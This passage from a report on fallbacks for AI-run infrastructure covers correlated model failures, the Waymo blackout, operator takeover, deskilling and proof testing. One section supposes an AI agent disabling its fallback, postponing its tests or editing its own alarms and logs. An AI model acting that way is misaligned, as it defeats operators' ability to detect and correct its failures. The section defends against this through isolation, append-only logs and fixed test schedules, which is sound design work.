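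Operators who want a second AI can at least choose one that is likely to share fewer of the first one's errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared text from 38 models by compressing it in pairs, since texts with similar patterns compress better together. They then scored how often each pair shared errors on ten other benchmarks, with zero meaning no more than chance. The most similar pairs scored 0.167, while the least similar scored 0.086, about half as much but still above chance. Comparing the meaning of the models' answers did not help predict shared errors, with scores of 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar.

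All of this evidence comes from exam questions and short programs. Two AI dosing controllers might share fewer errors than two language models, or more if engineers trained both on the same plant's records. In a flood unlike any in those records, both controllers would have to extrapolate. Conventional control may also dose badly in such a flood, but engineers can work out its response in advance.

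### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and acknowledges a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog.

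In its filing with California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The company says they had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stayed stopped at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

In those 11 hours the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of them the car drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. The count includes cars held up by other traffic, so not every stop was caused by an unlit traffic light or a slow answer. In *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the city's transportation authority (SFCTA) reported the figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that confuses stops with cars.

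Even so, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, according to SFCTA. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the head of the city's emergency department told a hearing that city staff had called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. She also said the trouble began almost as soon as the power went out, which is earlier than Waymo's account suggests.

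Waymo's human fallback was too small for a surge. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Suppose the number was the same in December and each answer took one minute. A single request would get an answer at once, but if all 829 cars in the area sent one together, the last would wait 12 minutes, even if no car in any other city needed help.

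The assistants could also only advise the cars, which do the driving themselves and may reject suggestions. If the driving software had failed, the assistants could not have steered the cars to the kerb.

The power cut disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and cars need a connection to reach a remote assistant. Waymo's premises also lost power, so it began calling cars back at about 3 p.m. One event therefore made the cars need more help, threatened their connection to that help, and affected the places where they were supposed to go. Waymo attributes the slow answers to the number of requests.

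Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right. It was sensible for each car to wait for confirmation, but hundreds of cars waiting at once blocked the streets. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis also blocked each other. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats every car separately.

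Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. This should help in the next power cut, but neither change gives the fallback more capacity for an earthquake or some other event that confuses the cars in a new way. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives would not say when they would increase that capacity. Outsiders cannot calculate how much is needed, because none of the seven companies that a US senator questioned disclosed how often remote assistants step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

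Other operators could make the same mistake when sizing their fallbacks. Suppose K-water kept three emergency crews for its 43 plants with AI, and each plant had a 1% chance of needing a crew on any given day. If the plants failed independently, more than three would need a crew on only about 1 day in 1,000. But if a faulty update reached all 43 on the same night, 40 would have no crew. Thapa and colleagues warn that shared AI suppliers can create this kind of risk even among otherwise unconnected organisations. A utility that counts on help from its neighbours should find out whether they use the same AI.

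### Keeping the fallback out of the AI's reach

A fallback with its own computers, sensors and power supply still isn't independent if the AI can change the fallback's settings. Suppose that in one out of ten AI failures, the AI has also altered something the fallback needs. Both then fail together about 1 time in 900, the same rate as when 10% of failures were shared, but here the common cause is the AI's permission to change the fallback.

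An AI agent can disable a fallback even without an attacker. Standby equipment uses energy and produces nothing until it is needed, so an agent told to cut energy costs could switch off the heating in a backup pump house. Nobody would notice until the pumps were needed on a freezing night. OpenAI has reported that AI agents changed settings in the systems around them during tests in 2026.

The AI shouldn't be able to change its alarms either, because recovery starts with detecting the failure. It also shouldn't be able to edit the records engineers use to find out what went wrong before they restart it. If it can edit the log of its own actions, engineers could end up relying on false records, as the Navy did with Bradken's falsified steel tests.

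The fallback should be able to cut off the AI without the AI being able to cut off the fallback. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs that send data out of the plant's control network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent way in. An AI that controls equipment needs a way to send commands back, but that channel can be restricted to the few settings the AI is supposed to control, within fixed limits. The agencies also want logs to identify the AI separately from any person or other machine, so that investigators can tell who or what changed a valve. Those logs should be kept on a system where the AI can add entries but not alter or delete them.

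An AI system can affect its fallback even without direct access to it. An agent that schedules maintenance, for example, could keep postponing the backup pump's test because production is busy. The fallback's tests therefore need a schedule that the agent cannot change. One bad software release can also stop both the AI and the backup controller if a supplier updates them on the same night, so the operator should update one and watch it for a while before updating the other.

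Keeping the fallback separate from the AI means extra work, because the fallback doesn't adapt when the AI does. After each change to the plant, an engineer has to retune the backup controller by hand, test it and sign off on the new settings.

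## Can human operators take over?

In a takeover, control passes from an AI to a human operator. A team of operators needs upkeep to remain a working fallback, as a backup controller does, but the team's decline is harder to see. Operators can lose the ability to take over while the plant's emergency plan, control room and staff list stay the same.

### Seven conditions

In the earlier example, a water works' AI doses too little coagulant in a storm. To take over, someone on shift has to notice that the settled water is getting cloudier and understand the state of the plant, including what the AI has done in the past hour and which of its commands are still pending. They need the authority to overrule the AI without first finding a manager, and controls that work without it, such as a dosing pump with a manual setting. They have to act before badly treated water leaves the plant, and they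 must still be able to choose a dose by hand. They also need enough colleagues to look after everything else the AI was running.

Takeover fails if any one of these conditions fails, so the chance of success is a product:

P(takeover works) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇,

where each p is the chance that a condition holds, given that the ones before it do. If each is 95%, takeover works only 70% of the time. Perfect training would raise one of the seven to 100% and the total to just 74%. A legal duty to have a person oversee the AI doesn't by itself supply any of the seven.

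### Bainbridge's argument

Computers were already replacing manual control in process plants when Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation removes the easy parts of an operator's job and leaves the hard ones. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which usually includes taking over when something goes wrong.

An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a novice overshoots, corrects too far and makes the process swing around its target. Timing and a sense of how strongly to act fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer run the plant may control it like a novice. The swings also make it harder to find a fault, because the operator can't tell whether the fault or their own corrections caused them. Operators usually have to take over when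 the process is already behaving oddly, which requires more skill than normal operation.

Knowledge of the plant fades in the same way. Operators acquire it by trying things and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Anyone who joined the ENEOS chemical plant after its AI took over may never have spent a shift adjusting the two valves every 15 minutes.

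Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. The tank in the earlier example is 5 m deep and fills at 0.01 m per second, so it would overflow in less than 15 minutes, even if it started empty. An operator who has to act sooner than that must do so before fully understanding the state of the process.

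Operators can't be relied on to watch the AI all day. Experiments on vigilance showed that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

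A good controller can also hide a fault. If a tank starts to leak, the controller opens the inlet further and the level stays normal. The operator sees nothing wrong until the inlet is fully open and the level starts to fall, and by then the leak may be large. An AI that compensates better will hide the leak for longer, unless the display also shows how far the inlet is open.

Bainbridge's paper argues its case with few data of its own, and control rooms have changed a great deal since it was published. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited the argument with case studies from three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. More reliable technology makes one of them worse, because operators who step in less often get less practice. The most successful automation may therefore need the most spending on operator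 training.

### How long takeover takes

Most measurements of takeover come from cars that drive themselves but sometimes ask the driver to take back control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, almost all in driving simulators. The mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but means for different groups and situations ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles.

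Part of that range reflects how much time the drivers had. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers took 1.14 seconds on average when given 3 seconds, and 3.04 when given 7.

Drivers took over faster if they had already done so in the same experiment, and if the car alerted them by sound or vibration instead of only on a screen. They were slower if they were holding a device or looking away from the road. Age had no consistent effect.

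The mean takeover time is a poor basis for designing a fallback, because some people take much longer. One group of older drivers, who were reading when the request to take over came, took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, which is common for data with a long tail of slow responses, a car that allowed 5 seconds would give about 29% of them too little time, and one that allowed 10 seconds would still give about 1% too little.

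Liang and colleagues found that takeovers go better when drivers have more time than they need, but worse when they have far too much. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. The review proposes predicting how long each driver will need in the current situation and adding a buffer, though this still needs testing.

These studies also define takeover loosely. They typically stop timing when the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10%, so a driver who swerves into another car can still be recorded as taking over quickly. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) acknowledges that the 129-study analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well, and that participants knew they were in an experiment. Takeovers on real roads looked faster, averaging 1.14 seconds across 1,143 cases from four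 manufacturers, but these were test drivers whose job was to watch the road.

The figures in seconds don't apply to a water works, where the operator can't see the problem through a windscreen. Practice and a good alert probably speed up responses there too, but some responses will probably still be much slower than the rest.

### What happens to skills people stop using

Pilots have worked with capable automation for longer than most operators. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues reported an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots still flew fairly well by hand, although they said they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation normally handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

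Hand-flying skills can also fade. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported on 126 airline pilots who flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. The two groups also flew different aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

Medicine has the first data on people who work with modern AI. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. In the three months before the AI arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of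 795 examinations. In the three months after, the AI was on some days and off others, and they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

These experts had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so the result is alarming if it reflects deskilling, the loss of an ability because a machine usually does the task. But the centres' caseload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't rule out other differences. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may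 lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might be responsible. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

Two other figures from the study support that doubt. With the AI on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before it was introduced. That difference could be chance, but this kind of AI usually raises detection, so something may have lowered detection whether or not the AI was on. The endoscopists also did 47% of their later examinations without AI, so they had plenty of practice. If the AI did cause the drop, reduced attention is a more likely explanation than forgotten technique.

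*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, classes the Polish result as an early signal because it comes from a single study without randomisation. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

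| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly from the first period to the last, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out deskilling. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland.

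The Polish study also measured endoscopists who were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian study measured endoscopists who had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. Even a temporary loss would matter in an emergency, because operators would have been using the AI until it failed. If an operation can survive the first few weeks without its AI, its staff might then recover their skills.

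None of these experiments took place in a control room, but they suggest that plant managers should worry at least as much about operators' diagnosis and attention as about their manual technique.

### The 737 MAX trim wheel

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had a manual fallback for MCAS, the automatic system that pushed the nose down in two fatal crashes. They could cut power to the motor that moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and move the stabiliser by hand with a wheel beside their seats.

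On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 shortly after it left Addis Ababa. According to Ethiopia's preliminary accident report, the first officer called for the cut-out switches about half a minute later, and the captain agreed. More than a minute after that, the first officer tried to trim the aircraft by hand and said it wasn't working. The pilots then apparently switched the electric trim motor back on so they could trim electrically. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

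The crew had a manual trim wheel but could not turn it far enough. Air pressing on the tail resists the wheel, and the load grows roughly with the square of the speed. At 340 knots, about the speed of Flight 302 at the time, the load is about 85% higher than at 250 knots. The pilots were also pulling hard on the control column to keep the nose up, which added to the load. Manuals for early 737s described how pilots could let the nose drop briefly to relieve the load, turn the wheel, pull up and repeat. Flight 302 had little height to spare for this manoeuvre.

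The crew had noticed the problem, had the authority to act and knew which switches to use, but they lacked a control that worked in the conditions the failure had created. An inspector on the ground would have found nothing wrong with the wheel. Plants can have the same weakness. For example, one person may be able to turn a hand valve easily during maintenance but not against full pressure.

The US National Transportation Safety Board argued that the crew's handling contributed to the crash, because they left the engines near take-off power and the aircraft kept accelerating. A slower aircraft would have been easier to trim. But if the trim wheel is usable only below a certain speed, the design of the fallback should account for that limit and give a crew surrounded by alarms a way to stay below it.

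Boeing also assumed that pilots would react to an MCAS failure within a few seconds. A congressional investigation found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and had called the outcome catastrophic.

### Fallbacks that exist on paper

Shelby describes an "AI resilience gap" between whether a model is accurate, fair and well documented, which is what most AI rules and standards cover, and whether the service continues when the model fails. Firms tend to confuse the two. In many firms, different teams handle them and rarely share records, so a model can pass every review without anyone asking what would replace it.

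To close the gap, Shelby proposes that firms list the AI systems behind each important service and sort them by how critical and how replaceable they are. Firms would also decide how much error they can tolerate, prepare fallbacks, and check how many services depend on the same supplier. Of the four risk tiers, the highest is for critical AI that nothing can replace, and the second is for critical AI with a workable fallback. The bank in the earlier example would move up from the second tier to the highest if it cut its contact centre too far.

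Shelby mainly argues that a written fallback plan gives no protection unless the firm also pays for what the plan needs. Human oversight counts only if the firm has enough staff who can still do the work without the AI and who practice the fallback often enough to keep it usable. The framework also covers detecting slow drift, which a monitor will miss if it checks only whether the model is running. Firms should therefore test the model on cases with known answers and decide beforehand how many errors count as a failure.

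The framework is a proposal, and Shelby supports it with invented examples rather than results. For physical plants, it also needs to require exercises that reproduce the physical conditions of an emergency. The two pilots of Flight 302 were trained and had a published procedure, but they still could not move the stabiliser. An exercise would have exposed this problem only if it had reproduced the aircraft's speed and the load on the stabiliser.

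The staffing, skill and practice needed for a takeover depend on the role operators normally play. Sharma and Pursiainen match their four modes of oversight to different tasks, and each mode has its own weakness when operators have to take over.

| Mode | The person's role | Tasks it suits | Likeliest obstacle to takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | None in routine operation | Balancing a grid within milliseconds | People arrive late and know little about the current state |
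| Human on the loop | Supervises and can override | Steady operation, maintenance forecasts | The supervisor doesn't notice the failure |
| Human in the loop | Approves each major action | Restoring service after an outage | Proposals arrive faster than anyone can judge them |
| Human in command | Sets goals and limits | Large failures, cyberattacks | The person in charge is out of practice at the controls |

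One plant may use several modes at once and switch between them as conditions change. A grid could balance automatically on an ordinary day and require approval for every step when restoring power after a blackout. Operators then have more to do when they are under strain. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress narrows attention and makes misjudgements more common, so putting a human in command doesn't guarantee good decisions. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that when AI acts directly on a process, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

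### Keeping people able to take over

The most direct remedy is to run the plant by hand on a schedule. Bainbridge suggested letting operators take control for a short period in each shift. The studies of pilots support this, since people keep the skills they use, but the Polish study suggests that regular work without AI may not be enough. Running the plant by hand for one hour in every eight-hour shift would lose an eighth of the AI's savings, so a plant that saves 10% to 15% of its steam with AI would save about 9% to 13%. Managers will prefer to schedule the practice for quiet days, which keeps it safe but gives operators little experience of difficult conditions.

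Operators can practise handling emergencies on simulators. Zhang and colleagues found that people take over faster when they have done it once before, which suggests that even a little rehearsal helps. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but operators need an expensive, realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. A plant whose AI learned on a simulator, as the one at ENEOS did, has already paid part of that cost. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training also has to cover general strategies for unfamiliar problems.

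Inaccurate simulation of the fallback can do harm. Boeing admitted in 2019 that its 737 MAX simulators had not correctly reproduced the force needed to turn the trim wheel. Pilots who practised on them could have become confident in a method that would fail at high speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration later added simulator practice with the wheel to the training for the aircraft's return to service.

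Minimum staffing is probably the most expensive remedy. The number of people an operation needs for manual control is roughly

people needed = number of processes × minutes per adjustment ÷ minutes between adjustments.

Suppose each of the eight processes at the Hwaseong water works needed a five-minute adjustment every 15 minutes. Manual control would take 2.7 people working full time, so a team of four could cope. If a storm meant adjusting every five minutes, the works would need eight people. Keeping one extra person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, since a week has 168 hours and people take holidays and fall ill. Four extra people per shift would therefore mean about 20 more employees at a works that has 25.

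Few utilities would pay for that, but they have cheaper options. Conventional controllers can run most of the processes, so that people have to take over only one or two. The plant can also cut its flow, or call in staff while the city draws on its reservoirs. Each option makes takeover depend on something else, such as full reservoirs or staff who can reach the plant in a storm.

Gradual handover reduces the peak in workload. The AI might return coagulant dosing first and keep running the filters until the operators are ready. The driving research supports giving people somewhat more time than they are likely to need, and doing so mostly takes engineering effort. But gradual handover works only while the AI is still available and trustworthy. It suits a planned withdrawal or a case where the model detects that it is near its limits. It doesn't help in a sudden outage, and if an attacker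 controls the AI, a slow handover gives the attacker more time.

Better displays help operators notice and understand a failure. Bainbridge recommended showing target values next to actual ones, and wiring the most important readings directly to the control room so that they stay available if the computer fails. CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators trained to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or their own senses. A few independent gauges cost little compared with extra staff. More alarms are also cheap, but dozens of flashing lights can make it harder to find the one that matters.

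### When people should not be the fallback

For some processes, none of these remedies is enough. Bainbridge argued that if a failure develops within seconds and without warning, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

The F-16 is good evidence for this view, because its automatic pull-up saved pilots after six warning systems had made no difference. Naming a person as the fallback for such a task can make it more dangerous, because the company may wrongly believe it has covered the risk, and the operator may get the blame if something goes wrong.

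An automatic fallback handles only the situations its designers planned for. Human operators are slower and less consistent, but they can sometimes improvise when a failure matches no procedure. They also have to find the cause of the failure and decide when it is safe to restart.

Operators can get some of both by dividing the work according to the time available. In the first seconds, an automatic device brings the process to a condition it can hold. In the next few minutes, operators carry out a few actions they have practised until they can do them without thinking, which Bainbridge called a way to "buy time". They diagnose the fault and take over properly only after that. The crew of the Thresher needed 20 minutes to isolate a simulated leak at the pier, which is far too slow for a flood at test depth but would be acceptable in a plant that was already stable. If an automatic valve has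 stopped the tank from overflowing and the city's reservoirs hold six hours of water, a team that needs half an hour to understand the plant can still be a good fallback.

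## Testing and auditing a fallback that is rarely used

If an AI stops controlling a pump that is in use, someone will eventually notice, but a backup pump can seize and stay broken unnoticed for years, until the AI fails and an operator tries to start it. Engineers call this a hidden failure. They look for hidden failures with proof tests, in which they run normally idle equipment to check that it does its job.

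### How often to test

Suppose a backup pump fails at random while idle, at an average rate of λ failures a year, and a proof test has just shown that it works. After t years, the chance that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt while λt is small. The chance climbs from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one, T years later. Since the AI can fail at any time in between, the operator needs the average:

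average chance of failure on demand ≈ (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT ÷ 2.

If a hidden failure occurs once every 50 years, λ is 0.02 per year. With yearly tests, the chance that the fallback fails when needed is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 1%. With a test every five years, it is 5%. The exact figure for five years is 4.8%, so the approximation slightly overstates the risk. At this failure rate, a fallback that fails 1 time in 100, as in the earlier examples, needs a test every year.

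Testing too often can make equipment less available, because a test can put it out of service. If each test takes the pump out of service for a day, yearly tests add 1/365, or about 0.3%, to the share of time it is unavailable, bringing the total to 1.3%. Monthly tests add 3.3%, which is far more than they save. The best interval with these numbers is about six months.

A test can also create a hidden failure. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators discovered eight minutes into the accident that two valves on the emergency water supply were shut. Somebody had probably left them that way after a test two days earlier. A proof test should therefore end with a person who didn't run it checking that everything is back in position.

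### Tests that miss some of the faults

The formula assumes that the test would reveal any fault. Suppose instead that the yearly test can reveal only 60% of the pump's possible failures, and the other 40% stay hidden for its whole life of 20 years:

0.6 × 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 + 0.4 × 0.02 × 20 ÷ 2 = 0.6% + 8% = 8.6%.

That figure is an average over the 20 years. By the end, the chance that the pump has an undiscovered fault is about 15%, even though it has passed every test.

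| Testing programme | Faults the partial test can find | Other faults | Average chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test every year | 0.6% | 8.0% | 8.6% |
| Partial test every month | 0.05% | 8.0% | about 8.1% |
| Partial test every year, full test every five years | 0.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Full test every year | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

Running the partial test twelve times as often barely reduces the risk, while four full tests in 20 years remove most of it. The Thresher's crew were running partial tests when they blew the ballast tanks for a few seconds in shallow water. The long blow on the Tinosa was closer to a full test. At an AI-run plant, switching the AI off for a minute and watching the display change is also a partial test. It shows that control passes to the backup controller, but not that the backup can dose coagulant in muddy water.

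The 60% coverage figure is invented, and a real plant has no easy way to measure coverage. Engineers have to estimate it by listing the ways the fallback could fail and judging whether the test would reveal each one. They will leave out faults that nobody has thought of, so the true coverage is probably lower than their estimate.

### Restarting a dead power grid

Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start. After a total blackout there is none, so grid operators pay a few stations to keep black-start generators, which can start on their own. Such a generator energises a line to a second station and helps it start. That station helps start others, and the operators gradually connect the separately powered areas. A grid may go for decades without needing this procedure.

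The test that US rules require of a blackstart generator ends when the generator energises a "dead bus", a set of conductors with no power on it, according to FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023). FERC is the federal energy regulator, and NERC writes the reliability standards for the grid. The test doesn't show that the generator can do its job, which is to energise the line or start the next station. Some utilities voluntarily test more than the rules require. They used the results to correct their restoration plans and computer models, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Federal study finds grid operators have sufficient blackstart resources*.

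Texas nearly had to use its plan during a winter storm in February 2021. For more than two days, outages at Texas power stations averaged 34,000 megawatts, almost half the state's record winter demand, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021). Operators in Texas and the south-central states cut off 23,418 megawatts of demand, the largest deliberate cut in US history. The grid stayed up, but the storm had also disabled some of the black-start generators needed to restart it, as Daily Energy Insider's *FERC study looks at resources needed to recover from blackouts* reports. All 28 black-start generators used natural gas as their main fuel, according to OK Energy Today's *FERC and others say Texas relies too much on natural gas* (2023). Gas supply depends on electricity and suffers in extreme cold, so the same storm could have caused a blackout and disabled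 the generators needed to end it.

After the storm, FERC and NERC examined how the Texas grid operator had confirmed that it had enough black-start generators. The operator had relied on simulations that assumed gas would keep flowing throughout the blackout. Some of the generators can also burn oil stored on site, typically enough for 72 to 96 hours at full output. FERC and NERC made a voluntary recommendation that tests start these generators entirely on oil, because starting one on gas and then switching to oil doesn't show that it can run without gas.

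Spain and Portugal had to restart their grids on 28 April 2025 after losing their entire load at 12:33, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Spain had hydroelectric stations that could start without grid power, as well as connections to France and Morocco, and operators had eight islands of power running by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest. But some black-start units failed, as heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports, and operators lost islands they had already built. They had to restart the southern island at 14:34 with power from Morocco, according to the Spanish government's report on the blackout. Half of Spain's demand had power again at 23:32, and 99.95% by seven the next morning.

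Portugal had two black-start stations at the time of the 2025 blackout. They started at 16:11 and 17:26, more than three and a half hours and almost five hours after the collapse, according to the encyclopedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*. Lusa (2025), the Portuguese news agency, reported failed attempts before both stations started. Portugal Resident's *Blackout “working group” hears how initial ideas may not actually be the answer* reports that Portugal has since added two more stations, and it also reports a warning that recovery could fail if operators don't coordinate it carefully.

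The restoration procedures had a flaw that tests of single generators could not have revealed. Spain's nuclear regulator, CSN, explains in its *Summary Report on the Events and Actions of the NPPs* (2026) that crews had to repeat many of the steps because the procedures were written for a local outage. With the whole grid down, power that had just returned could disappear again. The Trillo nuclear plant got its outside supply back at 14:03 and lost it four times before it stabilised at 20:28.

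The plans did eventually work, and recovery came far sooner than it could have in a country without black-start stations. But in both Texas and Spain, planners had assumed that most of the surrounding system would still be working. Operators of a water works make the same assumption if they rehearse losing its AI only while the power, the phones and the neighbouring works are all running normally.

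ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators, lists black-start capability and testing among the areas for improvement. According to Digital Substation, the full investigation recommends mandatory tests every three years, or after significant changes to voltage regulators or protection systems. If a fallback develops a hidden failure once every 50 years on average, a complete test every three years would leave a 3% chance that it doesn't work when needed.

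### Emergency diesels

A nuclear reactor needs power for cooling even after it has shut down and when the grid is down. When the Spanish grid collapsed, all seven of the country's reactors lost their outside supply. The four that were running shut down automatically. Emergency diesel generators started at all seven, and the plants relied on them until outside power was stable again.

CSN reports that one diesel failed to start. It was at Trillo, where the reactor was shut down for refuelling. Another diesel started and supplied the same equipment, and the plant still had more than the two working diesels its rules required in that condition. One event is not enough to give a reliable failure rate, but it shows why nuclear plants don't depend on a single generator.

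Other parts of the response had more trouble than the diesels. Three of the five sites struggled to locate relief staff. Communications were patchy at all five, and the regulator's inspectors at Almaraz could not reach its emergency centre by telephone until 21:35, nine hours after the blackout began. None of this endangered a reactor. An AI-run plant with a small night shift might depend much more on reaching staff by phone and getting them to the site.

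Routine tests find hidden failures. At the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in the United States, an emergency diesel engine stopped during a test after foreign material inside it caused a cylinder to fail, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Without the test, the engine would have failed during a blackout.

A short test is weak evidence of how a generator will perform in a long outage, however. *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators*, an analysis of two large sets of operating data, found that the usual reliability measures don't predict performance when the grid fails. Operators need to know the probability that the generator is available when the outage starts, the probability that it then starts and takes the load, and the probability that it keeps running. The chance of success is the product of all three.

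Suppose a diesel generator, once started, breaks down on average once per 1,000 hours of running. It will pass a one-hour test 99.9% of the time, but it will last through a three-day outage about 93% of the time and a two-week outage only about 71% of the time. Operators could run perfect one-hour tests for years without learning this. The same goes for an AI's fallback, since a backup controller may work well for an hour but later need a seasonal adjustment that nobody remembers how to make.

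A fallback's weak point may be a cheap part. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Five more reasons generators fail when you need them the most* lists battery failure as a leading cause of generator failure, because a diesel engine can't start if its starting battery is flat.

The nuclear industry also has a shared record of failures, which operators of industrial AI seem to lack. Idaho National Laboratory's *System Study* evaluates emergency power at 93 US reactors, using data from 1998 to 2024 on how often equipment had to start, how long it ran and when it failed. Forty water works that pooled their test results could get a rough failure rate for their fallbacks in a year or two, which might take a single works decades.

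### Causing failures on purpose

Some computing companies deliberately cause failures to test whether their systems can recover. In 2011 Netflix described Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's own servers at random. It runs during working hours, so if a service can't survive the loss of one server, its developers find out while engineers are there to deal with the consequences. In September 2014 Amazon had to restart many of the cloud computers that Netflix rented. The restart affected 218 of Netflix's more than 2,700 database servers, and 22 of those didn't come back, but the company reported no downtime.

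Banks run exercises on whole services, which can expose a missing team as well as a broken server. Under British rules, as Shelby explains, a financial firm decides how much disruption to each important service is tolerable, then has to show that it can stay within that limit in a severe but plausible scenario. But the limits usually concern how long a service is down, so slow drift in an AI's output doesn't breach them. Some exercises should therefore leave the AI running and make its output wrong.

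Physical plants can't directly copy Netflix's testing methods. Netflix has thousands of interchangeable servers, while a city may have only one waterworks, and water contaminated during a test stays contaminated after the test ends. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster, the worst nuclear accident in history, began as a test of backup power. Operators were trying to find out whether a turbine that was slowing down could run the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. They had disabled safety systems for the test, and the reactor exploded.

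A rough calculation shows how much risk a live test can justify. In the pump example, a yearly full test instead of a partial one reduces the chance that the fallback fails from 8.6% to 1%. If the AI fails once in ten years, the full test prevents

0.1 × (8.6% − 1%) = 0.0076 unrecovered failures a year,

or about one in 130 years. The yearly test is worth its risk if it causes an equally bad accident less than once in 130 attempts. That should be easy at a plant where staff are standing by and the AI is ready to take control back. If the AI fails only once in 100 years, the limit is one accident in 1,300 tests. A more reliable AI thus makes live tests harder to justify, and it also gives the fallback fewer real emergencies to prove itself in.

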